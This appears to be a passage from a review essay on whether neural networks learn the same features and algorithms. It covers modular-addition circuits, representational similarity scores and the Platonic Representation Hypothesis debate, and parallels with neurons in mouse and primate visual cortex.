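Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to a network's design could lead it to learn a different solution. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Ordinary transformers tended to use the clock algorithm, but a version whose attention weights were fixed and equal used one nobody had described before.

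This version also starts with points on a circle, but it averages them. The midpoint between 7 and 8 is (−0.68, −0.68), which lies inside the circle at 225 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on the same line through the centre, from 45 to 225 degrees. For example, the midpoint between 1 and 2 is at 45 degrees. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the circle into slices, like a pizza.

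To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle of the midpoint. It can do this approximately by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If the midpoint is (x, y), a simple version of the calculation is

first coordinate = |x| − |y|
second coordinate = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

For 7 and 8, this gives (0, 0.97). That point is at 90 degrees, so the answer is again 3. The score for each candidate is approximately

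pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle, a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. For example, the numbers in each of the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) lie on opposite sides of the circle, so both midpoints are at the centre. The network cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10, from the midpoint alone.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to distinguish the algorithms. When they kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, its score for the right answer fell for numbers far apart on that circle. The pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another, so combining circles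 corrects errors made with only one.

The two algorithms suit different machinery. The clock needs to multiply activations, which attention makes possible. The pizza needs only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can supply:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Zhong and colleagues varied how strongly attention could depend on the input. As they allowed more dependence, the networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a higher level of dependence.

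These two algorithms do not cover every case. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circles clean enough to qualify, and the share was 6 to 12 per cent in deeper ones. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### From clocks to shuffles

Chughtai and colleagues studied a broader class of tasks. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The rotations of a clock hand form a group, as do the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two operations, a and b, and must output the single operation equivalent to doing both.

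A group's operations can be represented by tables of numbers, called matrices, that multiply in the same way as the operations combine. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and score each candidate c with

score(c) = trace(M(a) · M(b) · M(c⁻¹))

M(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's main diagonal. If c is the right answer, undoing it cancels the effect of a and b, and the trace is at its largest. For rotations, the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the clock score, so the clock is a special case of this algorithm.

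Most groups have several basic sets of matrices, known as irreducible representations. For shuffles of five cards, the simplest useful one assigns each shuffle a single number, 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Multiplying the numbers for two shuffles gives the correct number for their combination, but this only narrows 120 candidates to 60. The "standard" representation assigns each shuffle a different four-by-four matrix, which is enough to identify it.

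The researchers tested their account by ablation. When they removed the part of the activations that held the product M(a) · M(b) in the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing (4.8). Removing parts that their account did not use had no such effect.

"A Toy Model of Universality" reports the same algorithm in two architectures and seven mathematical groups, with four seeds for each combination. This supports weak universality. But 50 networks trained on the five-card shuffles with different seeds did not all learn the same representations. Most often a network learned two, typically the one that tracks whether a shuffle is even or odd and the standard one. Others learned more representations or different ones, and none learned the largest.

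Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn the simplest representations, but found only a rough tendency to do so. The networks tended to learn the standard representation rather than another of the same size that would have performed better for the same total weight. Someone who had studied one network would know in general how the next one works, but not which matrices it uses.

### One shape behind the clock and the pizza

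In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that the clock and pizza networks had been the same all along. They collected all the first-layer neurons that used the same circle and studied them as one object. Before the ReLU, each of these neurons computes approximately

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where the angles φ and ψ vary from neuron to neuron. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, we can rewrite this as

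N(a, b) = cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

The neurons then all depend on the same two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. Over all pairs of inputs, these sums fill a disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the neurons encode four numbers, the coordinates of both points, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two points reduces the four numbers to two, which flattens the torus into the disc.

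Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published. The clock network contained the same disc as the pizza network, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in each. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the angles followed nearly the same pattern whether attention was fixed or flexible. The torus appeared in a simpler design that receives the two input numbers side by side instead of adding them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all these networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle, through different intermediate shapes.

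This removes the sharpest apparent counterexample to universality, but the networks still differ. Zhong and colleagues had also measured whether a small change to the encoding of a affects the scores in the same way as a small change to the encoding of b. It does in the pizza but generally not in the clock. In the later paper's appendix, this measure still separates networks with fixed attention from those with flexible attention. Some neurons in the networks with flexible attention also contain a term for the sum a + b, which suggests that attention does part of the clock's multiplication. The formula for N covers only neurons that respond in simple waves, so it does not explain networks that use other arrangements.

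*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by an overlapping team, describes what the networks share at a more abstract level. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. The sum 7 + 8 has remainders 0 and 3, and the only number in that range with the same remainders is 3.

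No such division is possible for 59, which is prime, so the networks approximate it. One group of neurons in a pizza network goes through 15 cycles over the 59 numbers, so it responds to numbers about four apart. Each group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several groups together leave only one. The same description fits a clock network because it leaves out how the neurons compute the sum, which is where the two algorithms were supposed to differ. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tracks several remainders when it adds, which suggests that the description may apply beyond toy models.

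### Comparing functions through their weights

All these comparisons depend on chosen inputs or on someone's interpretation of the network. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score, tensor similarity, calculated from the weights alone. Two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so comparing weights one by one would not work. The researchers therefore use networks that multiply pairs of weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU, which makes the whole network a polynomial.

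Suppose one network computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) with a single product, while another computes x₁ · x₁ and x₂ · x₂ and subtracts. Their weights differ, but both polynomials multiply out to x₁² − x₂². Tensor similarity in effect compares the multiplied-out forms without having to write them down. It equals 1 only if the two networks compute the same function on every input, apart from a positive scaling factor.

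Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network of this kind on modular addition and compared its weights at different stages of training. Accuracy on new sums jumped to 100 per cent, but the similarity scores showed that the network kept reorganising long afterwards. They also trained an image network to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. Tensor similarity detected this change, which was missed when comparing outputs on ordinary pictures.

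The score does not work for standard transformers, although the researchers report that polynomial versions perform about as well. The score also measures only whether two networks compute the same function. The two networks in the example score 1 even though they compute x₁² − x₂² in different steps, so a perfect score does not show that two networks share a circuit.

### Code models

Researchers can use programming languages to compare larger models, because the grammar provides a ready-made list of concepts. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust.

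To find the neurons for a concept such as the "for" loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that contained such a loop but otherwise differed. The neurons that were active for all of these prompts formed the concept's circuit. Wilam then removed those also active when the word "for" appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. If 1,000 neurons were active for all the loops and 900 of them were also active for the bare word, the concept's score would be 0.1, because 100 of the 1,000 would remain.

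Largely the same concepts had high scores in Qwen and DeepSeek, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. For both languages, the signal was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen, but around layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. In the circuits for six simple Python commands, such as "break" and "import", Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, whereas DeepSeek had almost none until layer 10.

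Scores were also two to three times as high for Rust as for Python in both models. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which leaves less room for a keyword to mean something else.

Wilam concludes that universality holds for what models represent, but not for where or how they process it. The first part of that conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Similar concepts score highly in Qwen and DeepSeek, but the scores depend heavily on how ambiguous each keyword is, and Wilam's method does not match individual neurons between the models. Two models could have the same ranking of concepts while using quite different features for every one. The difference in layers may also be partly due to the method, which uses the same fixed threshold to count a neuron as active in both models, even if one model's activations are generally larger.

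## Measuring similarity between whole representations

Comparing two networks part by part is slow and requires finding the parts first. A quicker method is to compare which inputs each network represents similarly. Suppose two networks process photographs of a dog, a wolf and a car. If each network's activations are similar for the dog and the wolf but very different for the car, the networks represent the photographs in a similar way, even if one has 500 neurons in the layer being compared and the other has 2,000. Representational similarity scores measure this agreement over many inputs, without identifying any feature or circuit.

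### Two scores

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of similarities. Let xᵢ be a layer's activations on input i, after subtracting each neuron's average. The similarity between inputs i and j is the sum of the products of their activations:

K(i, j) = xᵢ · xⱼ

If L is the same table for the second network,

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² · Σ L(i, j)²)

The sums cover every pair of inputs, including each input paired with itself. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 if one table is a constant multiple of the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They found that it could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random weights, which earlier scores could not do reliably.

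Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap considers only the closest inputs. For each of n inputs, let N_X(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in the first network, and N_Y(i) the k closest in the second:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If 3 of a photograph's 10 nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the photograph contributes 0.3 to the average. This score depends on which inputs are closest, not how close they are. If one network's distances were the squares of the other's, the overlap would still be 1, but CKA could be lower.

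### Why a high score does not establish a shared circuit

Two networks can get a perfect score without sharing any neurons. If one network's activations are a rotation of the other's, as in the earlier example of neurons u and v, every K(i, j) is the same in both, so both scores are 1. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score with this property because the order of a layer's neurons is arbitrary. But a circuit describes connections between particular features, and the score contains no information about them.

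Different computations can produce identical activations. If two networks each used a different pair of neurons from the earlier four-neuron example, they would give the same answer on every input and both scores for the output would be 1, but their circuits would differ.

Like probes, the scores can show that two layers carry similar information, but not that later layers use it in the same way.

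### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks become more alike as they become more capable. They hypothesised that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the events that produced them correspond to the world outside.

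Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with different designs, training data and objectives. They grouped the models by how well they did on a standard set of vision tasks, then measured neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. Models in the best-performing group had the most neighbours in common.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model processed the picture and the language model the caption, so each pair counted as one input. Language models that predicted text better had more neighbours in common with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The overlap was highest for CLIP, which had learned from pictures and captions together, and it fell when CLIP was trained further on image labels.

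This evidence came from neighbour overlap. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) that Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend" when they used CKA.

### How similar unrelated networks look

CKA can give two unrelated representations a score of 0.5, which may look like substantial agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score unrelated representations get by chance rises with layer width.

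Suppose each of two layers has d neurons, and all their activations are independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The similarity of an input to itself is about d. The similarity between two different inputs averages zero, with a typical size of √d. With n inputs, the sums in the formula for CKA are therefore roughly:

- **Numerator:** nd², because the n self-similarities contribute d² each and the other products cancel out.
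- **Denominator:** nd² + n²d, because squaring removes the signs, so the other entries no longer cancel.

Dividing the first by the second gives

chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,000 neurons per layer and 1,000 inputs, the chance level for unrelated layers is 0.5. Increasing the layers to 4,000 neurons raises it to 0.8. With 1,000 neurons per layer and 100,000 inputs, it is 0.01. Real activations are less evenly spread over the available directions, so their chance level is usually lower, but it still depends on layer width.

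The neighbour overlap expected by chance does not depend on the networks' width. If two networks' representations of n inputs are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, the expected overlap is 10/999, or about 0.01.

Depth can also inflate scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models require 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer models require 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to produce a high score by chance. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so raw scores can rise with size even if the models do not become more alike.

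### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired pictures with the wrong captions, recomputed the highest score over all layers, and repeated this hundreds of times. If τ is the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed, and s is the real score, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

For example, a real CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

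They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 of the Wikipedia pictures and captions. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA corrected for self-similarity | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

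All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, by both CKA and neighbour overlap. The result casts doubt on the claim that global similarity between vision and language models grows as the models improve, but it does not show that they lack such similarity.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs. After calibration, most pairs of models scored no higher than chance. The models had the same inputs as neighbours, but not the same exact distances between them. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. This claim is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

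### Whether calibration removed a real trend

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the global trend may have disappeared because of how Gröger and colleagues calibrated it. The chance level of CKA differs between layers:

chance CKA = √(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1)

D_A and D_B are the two layers' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions over which their activations spread. Calibrating the highest score over all layers subtracts a threshold set mainly by the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best.

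Suppose a small language model's best match with a vision model is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.2. Its calibrated score is then 0.25. A larger language model's best match is 0.5, but one of its other layers has a very high effective dimension, which raises the threshold to 0.4. The larger model's calibrated score is only 0.17, even though its best match is higher.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured the trend with a rank correlation between model size and similarity to vision models, where 1 means that similarity rises with every increase in size.

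| Family | CKA trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where raw CKA rose faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the models, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

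Shi and colleagues' explanation is plausible but incomplete. They predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the direction of the trend in LLaMA-1, but it reversed the trend to −0.88. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to rule out chance. The two teams also got different results with the corrected version of CKA. Its chance level is zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly affect it. Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06 within each family, but the trend vanished in Gröger and colleagues' comparison across families.

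Another of their checks raises doubts about the neighbour trend too. Huh and colleagues had trimmed extreme activations before comparing models. With trimming, the BLOOMZ trends in the middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without trimming, they were −1.00 and −0.92. A few very large activations can evidently determine whether models seem more or less like vision models as they get larger.

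### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated these two differences. As a global counterpart to neighbour overlap, it counted the links that two models' minimum spanning trees had in common, ignoring the links' lengths. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

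After calibration, tree overlap generally rose with model capability, as neighbour overlap did. They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depended on how well the two models agreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t)

D_X and D_Y are the two models' distances, scaled to be comparable, and t sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10 per cent, the weight is about 0.91 for t = 1 but 0.00007 for t = 0.01. Lowering the tolerance flattened the trend for both neighbours and trees. On this account, models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the inputs are.

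The evidence for the global half of this claim is weaker than it looks, because tree overlap is mostly another measure of local agreement. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of those that vision and language models shared. There were usually more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but it was unclear whether their number rose with model size.

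Local agreement is also modest in absolute terms. Shi and colleagues measured neighbour overlap between vision and language models on sets of captioned photographs. With 256 photographs and k = 10, the median overlap was 0.091, or about one neighbour in eleven. With 16,384 photographs, it fell to 0.0085. They describe a 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, which found a similar drop and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. For instance, two models might both group photographs of dogs together but differ in which two they place closest.

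Part of the fall in overlap comes from the test. In a larger collection, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of photographs, the overlap stayed roughly stable. The overlap expected by chance also falls, from 0.039 in the smaller collection to 0.0006 in the larger one. The measured overlap is therefore about twice the chance level in the smaller collection and about 14 times the chance level in the larger one.

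Bangachev and colleagues offer a model of how networks could agree on neighbours but not on distances. In the model, each input has a short list of attributes, such as "dog", "beach" and "running", which every network represents but weights differently. Two photographs that share many attributes will be close in every network, but their exact distance will depend on the weighting. Consistent with this, they found that alignment between models was often higher when measured on sparse-autoencoder features than on the original activations. This comes closer to showing that models share features than a score on raw activations does, but it still compares how inputs are arranged and doesn't match individual features across models.

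### Untrained networks

Shuffling provides a baseline for unrelated representations. Similarity scores also need a baseline from untrained networks, as do the labels of sparse-autoencoder features.

Usama and Chang (2026) provided one in *Convergence Without Understanding*, using 14 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Untrained versions of the models, with random weights, averaged a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap with k = 5 was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

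That overlap would be about 0.006 by chance, so calibrating by shuffling would barely change either figure. Shuffling breaks the link between the two models' inputs, but two untrained transformers still process the same words in similar ways. A calibrated score above zero can therefore reflect the text and the architecture rather than anything the models have learned. The comparison may depend on the layer, however, since trained models reached a CKA of 0.944 in their middle layers.

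Usama and Chang also found that the models' representations were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because each group had only about 200 problems and the layers were more than a thousand neurons wide. Neighbour overlap gives better evidence, and it was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584 on the easy ones. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they did not test this explanation.

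They then split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to represent a question in similar ways but differ more as they produce an answer.

Models with similar representations can depend on individual attention heads to very different degrees, which the similarity scores do not reveal. Usama and Chang switched off individual heads in six of the models, using 30 problems that each model had solved. Switching off the most important head they found changed 20 per cent of the answers in some models and 63 per cent in another. This measures general damage and does not identify a reasoning circuit.

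### From agreement to reality

Huh and colleagues also argue, as part of the Platonic hypothesis, that networks converge on the statistics of events in the world. Pictures and text both come from these events, and a better model captures more of their statistics. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) notes that their mathematical argument assumes a one-to-one correspondence between events and observations. Under that assumption no information is lost, so the same things tend to occur together in pictures as in text.

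Real captions omit much of the information in an image. "A dog on a beach" fits many photographs, and a vision model can represent differences between them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of data can carry different information, for example that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and that this may limit how far representations can converge.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* also objects that a statistical model of events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. This objection seems less serious, because the hypothesis could be restated as the claim that networks come to encode the same statistics.

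Landau and Keren accept a modest version of the hypothesis, that different models converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations. They object to drawing conclusions about reality from this agreement, because some of it may come from spurious correlations. For example, if dogs often appear on grass in both photographs and captions, two models could represent dogs and lawns as similar without either model distinguishing dogs from their usual surroundings. They suggest studying how models use their representations in particular tasks. Here, a researcher could test both models on dogs indoors and lawns without dogs.

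## Comparing artificial networks with brains

Engineers train most artificial networks on similar pictures and text, so similarities between the networks may partly reflect their training data. Brains developed very differently, which makes them a harder test of universality. Olah and colleagues already believed that brains contain curve detectors, so finding them in InceptionV1 did not predict anything new about biology. But if researchers discovered a feature in artificial networks and neuroscientists then found it in brains for the first time, Olah and colleagues would consider this "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists suggested to them that one such feature might be high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other.

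Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described neurons in mice that resemble these detectors.

### Two-part cells in the mouse

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two kinds of cell in V1. Simple cells respond to stripes or edges at a particular angle and position, while complex cells also respond to a particular angle but tolerate small shifts in position. Neuroscientists have mostly looked for such tolerance using stimuli chosen in advance, such as striped patterns, so they could easily miss kinds of tolerance they had not thought of.

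Ding and colleagues used a network to search for the stimuli instead. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of V1 neurons under a microscope, using a protein that glows when a cell is active. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. The next day, they tested the same neurons with new images that the networks had generated for them.

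They scored the model on photographs it had not seen in training:

score = correlation between predicted and recorded responses / highest correlation that the neuron's noise allows

For example, if a neuron is so erratic that even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only 0.5, a model that reaches 0.355 scores 0.71. The median score for 33,714 neurons in 14 mice was also 0.71.

For each neuron, the model first generated the image with the highest predicted response. It then generated 20 more images that differed from one another as much as possible, each with a predicted response of at least 85 per cent of the maximum. The features these images share are the ones that drive the neuron, which responds strongly even when the other features vary. In the mice, the varied images produced an average of 75 per cent of the response to the first image. Control images that were closer to the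 first image, but differed from it randomly, had only about half the effect of the varied images.

The images showed that many neurons have a receptive field with two parts. These neurons respond strongly when one part contains a fixed pattern in a fixed place and the other contains any patch of a preferred texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They tested it with new images that combined a fixed pattern on one side with random patches of texture on the other. These produced 86 per cent of the response to the varied images, compared with 31 per cent when the texture filled the whole receptive field.

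In 76.5 per cent of neurons, the texture-tolerant part preferred finer detail (higher spatial frequencies) than the fixed part, a property that resembles a high-low frequency detector. To test whether this preference could help find the edges of objects, Ding and colleagues replaced the birds and backgrounds in photographs with stripes. The model predicted that 99.1 per cent of the neurons would respond most to an image containing a boundary. The two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in how fine the stripes were for 39.2 per cent of neurons, only in their angle for 21.6 per cent, and in both for 38.3 per cent. By contrast, most simulated simple and complex cells preferred uniform stripes.

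The evidence is stronger for the two-part structure than for its role in finding boundaries, because Ding and colleagues tested the structure in living mice but tested the striped birds only in the model. Spatial frequency also had a weak effect in ordinary photographs. The predicted response had a median correlation of only 0.09 with finer detail in the tolerant part and −0.14 with finer detail in the fixed part.

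### What the wiring analysis measured

Ding and colleagues also used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a map of the connections between its neurons. They analysed 706 connected pairs, in which 19 neurons sent signals to 570 others. As a control, they used 18,162 pairs whose branches ran close together without forming a synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another.

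Ding and colleagues measured each neuron's tolerance by how much its varied images differed from one another, on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. In connected pairs, the receiving neuron scored an average of 0.16 higher than the sender, compared with 0.14 in the control pairs. They interpret this as a hierarchy within a single layer of cortex, in which less tolerant neurons send signals to more tolerant ones. That would fit Hubel and Wiesel's idea that complex cells combine the signals of several simple cells.

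The difference is small and seems to come from the senders. The receiving neurons were on average no more tolerant than their counterparts in the control pairs, but less tolerant senders formed more synapses for a given length of contact with other neurons. With only 19 senders, a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced this result.

The analysis also does not test whether mice build two-part cells from opposed groups of fine-texture and smooth-texture neurons, the way InceptionV1 builds high-low frequency detectors. To test this, researchers would need to identify many of the neurons that feed a single two-part cell and find out which textures they prefer. They would also have to include inhibitory neurons, because Ding and colleagues examined only connections between excitatory ones. Ding and colleagues expect more complete maps to show how several inputs together shape a two-part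 cell.

### Whether the 2020 test has been met

In a single passage of their discussion, Ding and colleagues write that the mouse property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be common to biological and artificial vision. The abstract of the earlier preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), made the stronger suggestion that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems", but the published abstract does not draw a parallel with artificial networks.

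The resemblance is real but incomplete:

| | High-low frequency detectors | Two-part cells in the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Finer side | Fine texture in general | Patches of a particular texture |
| Coarser side | Smooth texture in general | A particular pattern in a fixed place |
| How common | 15 of the 256 neurons in one layer | 76.5 per cent of cells prefer finer detail in the tolerant part |
| Likely use | Evidence for object boundaries | Evidence for object boundaries |
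| Inputs | Two groups of texture detectors | Unknown |

The mouse cells have an additional invariance, since one part of the receptive field tolerates shifts and the other does not. They are also more selective for texture. When Ding and colleagues replaced a cell's preferred texture with another cell's, the response fell to 74 per cent. The preference for finer detail on one side is typical of the mouse cells they studied, whereas high-low frequency detectors are a small, specialised family in InceptionV1.

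It is also uncertain whether the feature was new to biology. A press release from the University of Göttingen, *How mice see* (2026), says that the cells use a "previously unknown process". But psychologists reported in the 1980s that people tend to see regions of finer detail as objects and coarser regions as background. The discovery of individual neurons with this two-part structure seems to be new.

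*Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, a 2022 poster by the team, presents the mouse project as a way to avoid strong assumptions about which stimuli matter. The team did not set out to test the prediction or look for high-low frequency detectors, which makes the match more convincing in one respect. Sophia Sanborn, whom Olah and colleagues thanked in 2020 for discussing links with neuroscience, co-wrote the 2026 paper. However, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2023) had already described the two-part cells in a preprint that does not list her as an author.

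However, nobody had specified in 2020 how similar a biological cell would have to be to confirm the prediction, so it is easy to count a partial resemblance as a success. If the prediction was that some brain cells compare fine detail on one side with coarser patterns on the other, it has held up well. Whether brains contain the same feature, built by the same circuit, has not been tested.

The result may not extend to other animals either. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues found in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that the preferred images of mouse V1 cells have more complex structures than the simple striped patches that describe those of primates. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) found in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* that edges and stripes were consistently among the most exciting images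 for V1 cells in macaque monkeys. They were not looking for two-part cells, so their finding does not rule out such cells in macaques. But if two-part cells occur in mice and not in monkeys, they would be weak evidence for universality across brains and networks.

### Curves in area V4

Neuroscientists found cells that respond selectively to curves before anyone studied curve detectors in InceptionV1. Around 2000, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor reported that many cells in V4, a later visual area in macaques, respond to a particular curve at a particular place on an object's outline. One cell might respond strongly to a sharp bulge at the upper right of a shape but much less to the same bulge at the lower left.

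The V4 cells are more selective than the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which respond to a curve of the right orientation anywhere in an image, whether or not it belongs to an object's outline. The V4 cells might compute their responses from something like curve detectors, but their preference for a particular place on the outline requires a further step.

Karantzas and colleagues recorded 394 V4 neurons and generated images for them much as Ding and colleagues did for mice. Some of the most exciting images contained curved contours, while others contained textures, combinations of colours, or shapes that looked like eyes. The researchers also generated the images that excited each neuron least, which were just as coherent, and some of these contained a different arrangement of contours. Of the 205 V4 neurons that the model predicted well enough to study, 168 had graded responses. These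 neurons typically became more active than at rest for some images and less active for others.

In InceptionV1, early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit a curve detector, which loosely resembles suppression in V4 neurons. But the output of these artificial neurons cannot fall below zero, so inhibition has no visible effect on one that is already inactive, and researchers have to find the inhibition in the weights. A V4 neuron that fires steadily at rest can fire more slowly when inhibited, so recordings of its activity can reveal what suppresses it.

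InceptionV1's curve detectors and the V4 cells both respond preferentially to curves, but we do not know whether similar circuits produce this preference. The weights behind the curve detectors are public, but no comparable map exists for the inputs to a V4 cell.

### Concept cells and multimodal neurons

The most famous comparison involves cells that seem to represent a person. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. One cell responded to many photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to photographs and a drawing of Halle Berry, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and to her written name. Neuroscientists now call these concept cells.

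In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported something similar in CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to pictures of the word "spider", and to Spider-Man in costume or in a comic. Others responded to particular celebrities or politicians. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said that researchers had previously seen such neurons only in humans. He also said that CLIP's early layers contain many of the same features as other vision models.

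Both kinds of neuron respond to very different-looking images of the same subject. A photograph of Halle Berry and an image of her written name have almost no visual features in common, so a response to both must depend on a learned association between pictures and words rather than a shared shape or texture. This makes the parallel more interesting than one between edge detectors, which many simple vision systems contain.

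The concept cells may have a different function, though. They lie in the medial temporal lobe, which people need to form new memories. Patients with severe damage there can often still recognise familiar people, so the brain probably does not rely on these cells to identify a face. Quiroga and colleagues later found that some of the cells also respond to a spoken name. The part of CLIP that contains the multimodal neurons receives only pictures, so it can process words only when they appear in an image. CLIP then uses what this part has detected to choose a matching caption.

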